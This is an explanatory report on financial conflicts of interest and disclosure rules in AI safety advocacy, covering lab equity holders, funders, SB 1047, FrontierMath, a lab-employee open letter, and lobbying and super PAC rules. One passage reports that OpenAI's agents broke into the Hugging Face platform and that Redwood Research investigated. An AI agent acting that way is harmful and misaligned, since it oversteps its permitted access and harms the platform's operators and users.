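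Tarbell now funds whole projects as well as reporters. In October 2026 it pledged $10 million for AI journalism by the end of 2027, through a new fund for newsrooms (Tani (2026), *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at the public broadcaster NPR, and NPR will get a separate $250,000 (Abu-Fadel (2026), *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Podcast viewers won't see a note under an article, so the hosts would need to mention the grant themselves.

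A week earlier OpenAI had promised the same amount to another journalism scheme, the AI fellowships of the Lenfest Institute, which owns The Philadelphia Inquirer. Half is cash and half is credit for OpenAI's products, and OpenAI is the only funder of this round, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The programme is meant to help local newsrooms use AI, so it is less likely than Tarbell's to affect which AI stories they cover. But a local paper that depends on OpenAI for software and staff has good reason to disclose this when it writes about the company.

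## Does a financial stake in an AI company have to be declared?

Lab equity, meaning shares, options or other financial stakes in a company that develops advanced AI, can change in value when Congress passes an AI bill, while a reporter's donor-funded salary stays the same. Several of the best-known figures in AI risk advocacy hold lab equity, and so do some of their fiercest critics.

In the United States, senior federal officials must report their shares, but private citizens can generally argue for or against an AI law without mentioning theirs. Whether private citizens disclose them depends mostly on professional custom, the policy of an employer or funder, and their own judgment.

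### Which way a stake pushes

The same shares can make one proposal profitable for their owner and another very expensive, so it is too crude to discount everything the owner says, as critics often do.

Someone who owns part of a leading lab gains from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A licence that costs every company $10 million would barely affect a firm with billions in revenue, but a start-up may give up. The same owner may lose from rules like those in Utah's HB 286, which exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A halt to development would probably cost the owner most, since investors value these companies for their expected growth. By contrast, someone who owns shares in a company that sells safety testing gains from new duties to test models, because they bring in customers.

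A spouse's shares create the same incentives as one's own, with loyalty added. Selling them removes the money but leaves the marriage.

When a charity's donor owns part of an AI lab, the effect on the charity's staff is less direct. The donor may have more to give if the lab does well, so staff may hesitate to criticize the lab. This is more likely to keep them quiet about that company than to make them support a particular law.

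Past grants to a company bring the funder no financial return, but they tie its reputation to what the company becomes. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. A funder that helped a lab grow may find it hard to conclude later that the lab should never have been built.

Payment for research gives the researcher a reason to please the client, who may want a flattering result or simply silence about the arrangement.

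### Why a statement against one's own interest counts for more

People rarely say something that will cost them money unless they believe it. US courts rely on this when they accept some second-hand statements that would have damaged the speaker's finances.

Suppose half of the people who believe AI is dangerous would call for a slowdown if it cost them nothing, and one in ten of those who privately doubt the danger would too, perhaps to fit in. A believer is then five times as likely as a doubter to call for one. Now suppose a slowdown would wipe out their savings, so that only a fifth of believers and one in a hundred doubters would still call for one. Fewer people speak up, but a believer is now twenty times as likely as a doubter to do so.

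Speaking against one's own financial interest is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong about AI. It is also evidence only if the statement puts the speaker's money at real risk. A shareholder who calls for a slowdown that no government is likely to impose risks little. An argument that suits the speaker's finances may still be right, but listeners should check it without relying on the speaker's authority.

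### Tallinn and Moskovitz

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz and former Google head Eric Schmidt joined it, according to EA Forum. Tallinn has talked openly about his investment. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he put money into AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". He had mixed feelings about Anthropic because he liked its focus on safety but thought it might speed up the AI race. He declined a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his concerns.

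By 2023 he had decided that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power companies could use to train new models. He still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious lab, but he said he was "not sure if they should be" doing the work. A cap would have constrained a company he partly owned, so his support for it is fairly good evidence that his fear is real.

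In an online discussion, Tallinn agreed it was fair to ask why someone who fears AI invests in it. He said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that Anthropic's founders would have raised the money without him, that he can give more when he is richer, and that safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly. He also said he can't easily turn his holdings into cash, which limits his giving. A critic answered that investing looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to criticise the company later. That may be true of many investors, though Tallinn did criticise Anthropic in Semafor.

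The hostile case against Tallinn concerns his funding of ControlAI. In September 2026, politicians in Britain and the United States brought forward bills to ban superintelligence. According to reporting quoted by sayerji (2026), ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one, and Tallinn is the only ControlAI funder the press has named. Sayerji's article claims that the American bill's definitions would burden companies that let anyone download and modify their models, while sparing closed companies such as Anthropic. It adds, citing Wikipedia, that Tallinn is an observer on Anthropic's board.

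The alleged financial motive doesn't fit well. Anthropic could gain an advantage over companies with open models, but a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, would also threaten the most valuable product it might build. Someone who wanted to raise Anthropic's share price could support laws that put the company at much less risk. The article also had to withdraw its claim that ControlAI drafted both bills. Its complaint about disclosure is stronger. If the article is right that ControlAI's website names no funders, a legislator who reads the site can't learn that Tallinn is one of them, let alone weigh his stake in Anthropic. The funding pages of Encode and the Future of Life Institute have the same gap.

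Moskovitz went further than Tallinn in giving up personal gain. According to the Washington Examiner, he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025. If so, he no longer profits when Anthropic's value rises, but his charity does, so it would have more to spend on AI safety if one of the companies it worries about does well. The transfer would therefore not have removed the reason to disclose the stake.

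Funders outside effective altruism have also bought Anthropic shares. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together spent $7.5 million on just under 250,000 shares sold by the estate of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Omidyar Network had earlier been the main funder of the advocacy group Encode. Critics who mention only Tallinn and Moskovitz therefore miss some of the advocacy groups' links to Anthropic.

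### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky has a more direct conflict of interest than either investor, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic and he now works there. He led development of the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for handling dangerous models, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

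All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026. On those figures, Daniela Amodei's pledge would be worth about $5.4 billion, and she would keep about $1.4 billion. The pledge isn't legally binding.

Karnofsky disclosed the tie well before he joined Anthropic. While he was still at Open Philanthropy and beginning to work on safety standards for AI companies, he wrote that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning his wife's position if he wasn't sure the other person knew. Few people in this debate have described doing anything similar. He later explained that his wife wasn't planning to sell all her equity, partly because it carried important voting rights, and that selling wouldn't help much because he still couldn't claim to be impartial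 about a company she ran. He moved to a role without authority over grants and told readers to decide for themselves how to weigh his conflict of interest.

In his defence, Karnofsky has also said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocates would lower the value of his family's equity if it had any effect. One questioner had used the same fact to accuse him, suggesting that he might be among the ten people who would personally lose most from a pause.

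Both are right about the money. A pause would cost him money, which makes his stated belief more credible. But he hasn't spent his time campaigning for one. Transformer quotes him arguing for approaches that help companies do "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", and critics see this reasoning as conveniently suited to Anthropic. Someone could make the same choice because they sincerely think a pause is politically impossible, or because their stake has made them less enthusiastic about one, perhaps without their noticing. His disclosures let readers consider the second explanation but can't rule it out.

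According to Open Philanthropy, staff who recommended grants also had to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might conflict with their work, and update the list at least once a year. These lists help managers keep someone with a conflict away from a grant, but they don't help the public. One of Karnofsky's questioners pointed out that Open Philanthropy had decided in 2017 to stop publishing most disclosures of this sort.

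### Charities that expect money from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's new wealth will probably spread these conflicts to charities that have never owned its stock. In February 2026 the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of stock. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Semafor expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main vehicles for those assets.

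Some of the likely recipients are supposed to check the companies' work. Anthropic's new policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might do these reviews. A reviewer might then depend on donors who would lose money if it published something damaging to the company.

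Charities have different policies on money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests how dangerous AI models are, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it has been stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center doesn't currently accept personal gifts from employees of frontier companies. When Transformer asked, the research group FAR AI, CAIS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about extinction from AI, had no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

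Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. She has her own interest in the funding, and funders may have other reasons for turning down a protest group. But donors who hold shares in a lab have a financial reason to prefer safety research to campaigns against that lab, which is consistent with her complaint. Transformer's reporter expected protest groups to receive little of the new money.

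The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Coefficient Giving expects more donations if OpenAI and Anthropic go public successfully, which could be a reason to go easy on OpenAI. But a harsh report on OpenAI might help Anthropic, the company in which Moskovitz had his stake. The funding link is worth disclosing, but nobody can predict from it what Redwood would write.

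### Gray Swan and SB 1047

Dan Hendrycks, CAIS's executive director, had a financial interest that favoured regulation. In 2024 CAIS's lobbying arm was one of three co-sponsors of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take steps against catastrophic harm. On 19 July Pirate Wires (2024), a publication hostile to the bill, reported that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety company that had launched publicly that week. The article argued that Gray Swan's tools seemed well placed to supply the audit data the bill would require. Fortune (2024) later summarised the critics' argument that the bill would make companies buy what Hendrycks was selling.

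Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) announced that he would give up his entire stake, to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and stay as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on SB 1047, would never be a compliance auditor and had not designed its products to meet the bill's audit requirements.

Gray Swan's denial is plausible, but even if the company never sold an audit, a law that made large developers worry more about safety could have led them to seek security products. Hendrycks therefore had an interest to declare once he both owned part of the company and supported the bill. The published accounts don't show whether he had told legislators about it before Pirate Wires reported it.

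Hendrycks then gave up his shares and continued to support SB 1047, which is better evidence about his motives than the company's statement. Someone who had backed the bill to enrich Gray Swan would have kept the shares and dropped the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill and drew on anonymous sources in the campaign for it, values the stake at about $20 million, though any valuation of such a young company is uncertain.

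He took similar precautions as a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He told TIME that he held no equity there and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. He still had a professional tie to xAI, which was relevant to SB 1047 because the company supported the bill.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark involved late disclosure of funding, not an equity stake. Epoch accepts money from large AI labs, according to Transformer. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch did not publicly credit OpenAI until December, around the time OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had achieved a record score of about 25%.

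In January 2025, after complaints that some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Epoch also kept back a separate set of problems to check OpenAI's results.

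OpenAI had an obvious interest in a test that made its new model look impressive. That doesn't show that it cheated, and the secret set was a sensible protection. The late disclosure still mattered, because readers of the announcement needed to know that the company reporting the score had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. Advocates have reason to care too, because they use such scores as evidence of how fast AI is advancing. The mathematicians had a different complaint, since some of them might have refused to help if they had known about OpenAI's role. A funder's demand for secrecy doesn't excuse Epoch, because Epoch could have refused the contract or told its contributors that it couldn't name the client.

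### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, shortly after the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day and counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

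The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The statement did well on disclosure. Most signatories gave their name and employer, and many gave a job title. The 267 anonymous signatories still named their employer. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, was listed as a consultant to Anthropic. The list didn't mention shares, but a reader could reasonably assume that many employees of these companies hold some.

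OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement signed by employees who want the option to slow their own industry, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape its language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Altman also said that pacing was "in everyone's interest". These reactions make it less clear that the signatories were speaking against their own interest, as many readers probably assumed at first.

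He may be right, but for a reason that makes the statement weaker evidence. If two labs both fear an accident and both slow down, they keep their places in the market and run less risk. If only one slows down, it loses customers to the other. So each keeps going, although both would prefer that both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma of Axios' title. An agreement that binds everyone would give both labs what they prefer, so a lab gives up much less by asking the government for one than by slowing down alone. A company that is already ahead might even benefit, if the agreement made it harder for others to catch up.

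Some signatories worried about this too. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. The Decoder also noted how much the signatories disagreed.

Individual comments were riskier for employees than the joint text. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build something smarter than humans "insane and suicidal", given that nobody yet knows how to control it. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely. No marketing department would write such sentences, and both employees put their names to them, so they are good evidence that some people inside the labs are frightened.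 They are much weaker evidence about the average employee, since only a small minority signed. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the statement. The Stanford Review, in an article attacking the campaign, treats this as evidence that effective altruists staged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. It traces the past jobs and donations of Guidelight's leaders, and Encode's funders. But it wrongly describes the statement as a call to slow development, and it quotes an open acknowledgement of the two groups' support. It also wrongly says that Tallinn currently leads the Future of Life Institute, when he sits on its board. The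 funding links are real, and readers would have benefited from knowing that Tallinn has a stake in Anthropic as well as supporting Encode, but that can't explain why a chief scientist at OpenAI or Meta signed.

The Review also suspects orchestration behind Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who signed the statement and resigned in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before his own announcement, so he had clearly prepared the publicity. But he could have planned the announcement and still believed what he said. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which means he gave up money to speak out, and that is stronger evidence of sincerity than a thousand signatures that employers endorsed.

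### Are extinction warnings marketing?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, thinks warnings about existential risk serve AI companies. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), he compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in 1953 and chose to call for more research instead of fighting the evidence against smoking. He argues that AI companies distract politicians from present harms by talking about future ones, and suggest that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then ignored it, and that in September that year the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning while praising the industry's voluntary rules.

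In October 2025, David Sacks made nearly the opposite accusation, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. Dario Amodei rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

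Kayser-Bril says AI companies use fear to avoid regulation, while Sacks says Anthropic uses it to obtain regulation, so evidence for one account tends to undermine the other. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with a joint plot by the largest companies to capture regulation. Their opposition fits Kayser-Bril's account better, at least for OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed a public warning about extinction the year before. Anthropic supported the bill after legislators took account of its objections, and it has since funded a campaign for AI safeguards. That fits Sacks's account better, though a company that believed its own warnings would also do this.

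Neither version explains where the warnings came from. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI persuaded Tallinn of the danger in 2009, before DeepMind or Anthropic existed. The March 2023 moratorium letter came from the Future of Life Institute, and Tallinn complained that Anthropic and other labs wouldn't sign it. Later that year ControlAI, a group that feared extinction, campaigned for stricter rules in the EU's AI Act at the moment when, according to Kayser-Bril, such fears were helping companies to weaken them. Many of those who warn most loudly want to go further than the labs do. Nate Soares of MIRI, for example, accused "Pacing the Frontier" of playing down the danger.

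Kayser-Bril has a point that an executive's warning can make a product sound impressive and commits the company to nothing if no binding rule follows. He concedes that he doesn't know of any secret plan, and thinks it more likely that executives saw that the story worked. That would be a reason to discount what AI executives say about extinction, but not what people without lab equity say, and it doesn't affect whether the danger exists.

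### The accusers' own stakes

Gizmodo noted that Sacks was a special government employee, a status for part-time or temporary government workers, when he attacked Anthropic. The next month, The New York Times reported that his financial disclosures showed 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and he had sold some holdings. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the rules.

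Sacks has a financial interest in the policies he argues for. Many of his companies could gain from lighter regulation, and few would profit if Anthropic won the rules it wanted. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, just as Tallinn's shares don't make Tallinn's wrong. But Sacks treats Anthropic's commercial interest as a reason to distrust its warnings, and by that standard his readers should have been told about his portfolio alongside the accusation. His acknowledgement that superintelligence carries a "nonzero risk" deserves more weight than his attacks on those who stress that risk, because it doesn't benefit his investments.

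The SB 1047 debate had a similar case on the opposing side. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote an article in Fortune arguing that the bill would badly damage open-source AI. Members of Congress cited it in a letter against the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, in her own statement. According to Astral Codex Ten, neither the article nor the politicians mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which led the public campaign against SB 1047. Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan after critics found it within days of the company's launch, whereas Li was the first person Governor Newsom named to his new group of AI advisers on the day he vetoed the bill.

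## What does the law require advocates to disclose?

No law required Fei-Fei Li to mention her start-up when she criticised SB 1047 in Fortune. American disclosure rules apply to particular activities, such as paid contact with officials, work for a foreign organisation and spending on elections, and writing an opinion article isn't one of them. An advocate who does several of these things may have to file with several offices on different dates. The table covers the main American rules and the European and British registers that AI campaigners are most likely to encounter.

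| Rule | Who must file | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying Disclosure Act (US) | Firms and organisations with paid federal lobbyists, above a money threshold | Clients, lobbyists' names, bills and issues, approximate sums |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act (US) | People doing political or publicity work in the US for a foreign government, organisation or individual | Contracts, payments, activities, copies of material |
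| Form 990 (US) | Most tax-exempt organisations | Income, spending, senior pay, grants made |
| House witness rule (US) | Witnesses at House hearings who don't speak for a government | Related money from the US or foreign governments; posts in organisations with an interest |
| Campaign finance law (US) | Candidates, parties, super PACs and others who spend on federal elections | Donors above $200, payments, candidates supported or opposed |
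| Transparency Register (EU) | Organisations that want regular access to the main EU institutions | Goals, lobbying costs or budget, clients or large donors |
| Register of Consultant Lobbyists (UK) | Firms that clients pay to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants | Clients' names |

### Lobbyists and foreign agents

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one paid contact with members of Congress, their staff or senior federal officials, and who spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying in a three-month period. An organisation that lobbies for itself must register once it employs such a person and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Ten employees who each spend 15% of their time lobbying do as much as one and a half full-time lobbyists, but their employer need not register because none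 of them meets the definition.

The Act also does not cover testimony to a committee, articles, speeches, or appeals that ask the public to contact Congress. It would therefore not have covered Encode's text messages about HB 286 even if the bill had been in Congress. A funder appears in the filings only if it gives more than $5,000 in a quarter and helps to plan, supervise or control the lobbying. A donor who pays for a whole lobbying team but leaves the strategy to the staff is not listed. States keep their own registers, which reporters used to find Encode and the Secure AI Project in Nebraska and Tennessee.

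The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 is stricter. It covers people who try to influence American policy or opinion at the request or direction of a "foreign principal". Registered agents must put a conspicuous notice on the material they distribute. When they testify to Congress for the foreign principal, they must also give the committee their latest registration statement. Outside elections, these rules are the closest US lobbying law comes to requiring active disclosure.

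In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about European influence on American AI policy. He questioned whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit based in Britain, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The letter asked for information and did not establish a breach. The question wasn't frivolous, because a foreign principal can be any organisation based abroad, and FARA's definition of political activity covers almost any attempt to change US policy. FARA exempts academic and scientific work, but Justice Department regulations withdraw the exemption from people who also do political work for the foreign organisation. The answer would depend on what GovAI's staff did in Washington. Publishing research on AI licensing would probably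 be exempt, while urging a Senate office to support it might not be.

Americans would have learned little from registration about the influence that worries most critics of AI safety groups. One of GovAI's main funders was Open Philanthropy, an American organisation, so a notice describing GovAI as foreign would have drawn attention to Britain rather than to Moskovitz.

FARA is also fairly easy to avoid. Someone who works for a private foreign organisation can usually register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct that resembles traditional espionage.

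### Tax returns and testimony

Most tax-exempt organisations must file Form 990 with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year and give a copy to anyone who asks. A separate part of the form, Schedule B, generally lists gifts of $5,000 or more. Charities must give the IRS the names of these large donors but can remove them from the public copy. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) organisations have had to report only the amounts to the IRS, not their donors' names. The Supreme Court has limited states' power to make charities hand over donor lists.

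Private foundations must publish both their donors and their grants, so outsiders can trace a gift such as the Heising-Simons Foundation's $100,000 to Encode through the foundation's disclosures. Individuals don't have to publish their gifts, and outsiders know what Tallinn funds mainly because the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses to publish a list.

The returns also arrive late. A group whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file and can extend the deadline to November. If Public First Action follows that calendar, its return for 2026 may not appear until a year after the midterms. It will show the size of the largest gifts but not who made them.

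Form 990 has a space for the organisation's mission. "Promoting the safe development of AI" would be an acceptable answer, and it would fit a group concerned about chatbots as well as one concerned about extinction.

The House of Representatives' "truth in testimony" rule requires witnesses who don't speak for a government to disclose grants, contracts or payments from the US or a foreign government that relate to the hearing. The requirement covers the current calendar year and the previous two. Since 2021 these witnesses have also had to say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the subject. An AI executive would have to list relevant federal contracts but not shares or gifts to a super PAC, and a campaigner whose salary comes entirely from one philanthropist would not have to name the philanthropist.

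If Joseph Gordon-Levitt had testified before a U.S. House committee instead of one in Utah, the House disclosure rule would have covered the positions he held himself, but not the board seat that The Dossier says his wife once held at Effective Ventures. The U.S. Senate has no equivalent rule that binds all its committees.

### Brussels and London

The EU's Transparency Register is formally voluntary, but lobbyists who don't join can't meet commissioners or get a long-term pass to the European Parliament. A registered non-commercial organisation must publish its budget and name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget. A registered group in the Future of Life Institute's position, with one donor providing 99% of its revenue, would have to name that donor, though it could leave the name out of its American tax return.

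The register's code of conduct also comes closer than any of the American rules to requiring advocates to state their aims. Registrants dealing with EU institutions must identify themselves and declare the interests and objectives they promote. If the director of the imaginary Clear Picture Project spoke to a member of the European Parliament only about deepfake victims, when her organisation valued the law partly as a precedent, that would be hard to reconcile with the code. The requirement would be hard to enforce, because officials can check a donation against accounts but have no similar record for checking an objective. The usual penalty is removal from the register.

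Britain requires much less disclosure. The Transparency of Lobbying Act of 2014 created a register for consultants who contact ministers or permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants, on behalf of paying clients. The register gives the clients' names but not the fee or the subject. ControlAI doesn't have to join, because it lobbies on its own behalf. The Act also doesn't cover contacts with ordinary MPs and peers.

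ControlAI is a private company without charity status, and it files the brief accounts that Companies House, the UK company register, accepts from the smallest companies. These accounts don't disclose its income, spending or funders. Since July 2025 a separate British scheme has required people who lobby for a foreign state to register, but it doesn't apply to private foreign donors such as Tallinn. So a British campaign on AI can draft legislation and recruit more than a hundred lawmakers without any of these registers showing who paid for it.

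### Public First Action's $5.5 million

US election law produces a fuller record than any of these. In 2010 the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* that the government can't limit independent political spending by corporations and unions, and a lower court then allowed groups now called super PACs to raise unlimited sums for it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Dark money super PACs pour $1B into US midterm races*. An individual can give a candidate only $3,500 but can give a super PAC millions. The super PAC must report each donor above $200, along with the donor's occupation and employer. When the donor is an organisation, the report names only the organisation.

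Public First Action used this gap. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Observers widely expected the money to pay for campaign advertisements until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported Anthropic's statement that it had barred that use. Public First Action sent money to its three super PACs anyway, at least $5.5 million by April, and their filings listed Public First Action as the donor.

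Transformer inferred that the whole $5.5 million must have come from other people, since Anthropic's gift couldn't pay for elections. The group declined to discuss its donors. Six individuals had given to the super PACs directly, and their names were public. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000.

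Anthropic's gifts can still increase how much Public First Action may spend on elections under tax law. A 501(c)(4) must work primarily for social welfare, which lawyers commonly take to mean that election spending must be less than half of its total spending. If Public First Action spends all of the $40 million that Anthropic has now given it on education, it can spend nearly $40 million of other donors' money on elections. Nothing suggests that Anthropic gave the money for this reason.

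Federal law forbids making political contributions in someone else's name. A donor who told Public First Action to pass a particular sum to a super PAC could be breaking this law, but simply supporting a group known to fund super PACs usually doesn't violate it.

Cohen was right when he told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard". Popular Information's *$1.4 billion in dark money* (2026) counts $1.4 billion in midterm money from non-profits that don't disclose their donors, more than six times the 2018 figure. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a non-profit that supplied at least $26 million to a cluster of Democratic super PACs within weeks of forming and now faces a federal complaint from a watchdog.

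But Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, and Transformer criticized anonymous election money as a poor fit with that priority. The group could answer that model safety and election finance are different subjects, as Transformer acknowledged. Transformer's criticism carries some extra weight because its main funder also funds much of the AI safety movement.

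### Money through a Latino group

Public First Action's transfers to its own super PACs grew quickly. Axios reported that the group raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time Alex Bores lost his New York primary. Transformer put the transfers at over $11 million by the start of July. Shortly before the election, Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found from FEC filings that the super PACs had received $1 million, $15.4 million and $7.9 million from Public First Action. The total, $24.3 million, was more than four times the April figure.

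Another $2 million went to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that exists to elect Latinos. It spent $1 million on ads for Manny Rutinel, a Democrat running for a House seat in Colorado, and $1 million against his primary opponent. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reported the transfer the day after he won. Latino Victory Fund didn't have to report it until later in July.

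A spokesman for Public First confirmed the gift and said that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements. The advertisements dealt with immigration, drug prices and voting rights, and didn't seem to mention Rutinel's position on AI. A Colorado voter who looked up the advertiser before the primary would have found a Latino organisation that had existed for years and had endorsed Rutinel the previous October. After July the voter could also find Public First Action, but not its donors.

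Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, compared this to "pop-up" PACs, which groups create so close to an election that they don't report their donors until after the vote. She was commenting on the tactic and didn't know which groups had used it. The arrangement was legal, and it had an innocent rationale, since an established Latino group may campaign better in a district that is 40% Latino. But that was no reason for Public First to keep quiet before the vote. Earlier in the year, it had backed Scott Wiener, the Californian legislator behind SB 1047, through another group's PAC, and that support became public well before election day.

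### The totals after the midterms

Wiener and Rutinel won House seats in November. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives spending totals and results for both networks. Koltai is the source for the transfers described below.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main group | 501(c)(4) with three super PACs | Super PAC with affiliated super PACs and a 501(c)(4) |
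| Largest named source | Anthropic, $40 million, barred from election use | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million |
| Passed by the main group to its affiliated super PACs | $24.3 million | $40 million |
| Spent on the midterms | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, before the last results |

If Public First's own count is right, at least 39% of its spending passed through the channel that hides the original donors. The share may be higher, because the filings Koltai used don't cover the last days of the campaign.

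The two networks' totals add up to $117 million, which is hard to match with public records. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found only $79 million in AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the difference is spending on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Issue advertising probably accounts for some of the rest. Television and radio advertisements that urge people to call a politician, without telling them how to vote, are exempt from FEC reporting if they air more than 60 days before the general election. Online versions are always exempt.

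### Leading the Future names its donors

Leading the Future is itself a super PAC, so its filings name its donors. Koltai puts the network's receipts at $125 million, while Citation Needed puts them at $80.8 million. The lower figure is more likely, because Stan, citing WIRED, reports that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. Subtracting its $54 million of spending leaves about $27 million from the lower total and $71 million from the higher one. Koltai may have counted the same money twice, once as gifts from Andreessen Horowitz and once as gifts from its two founders.

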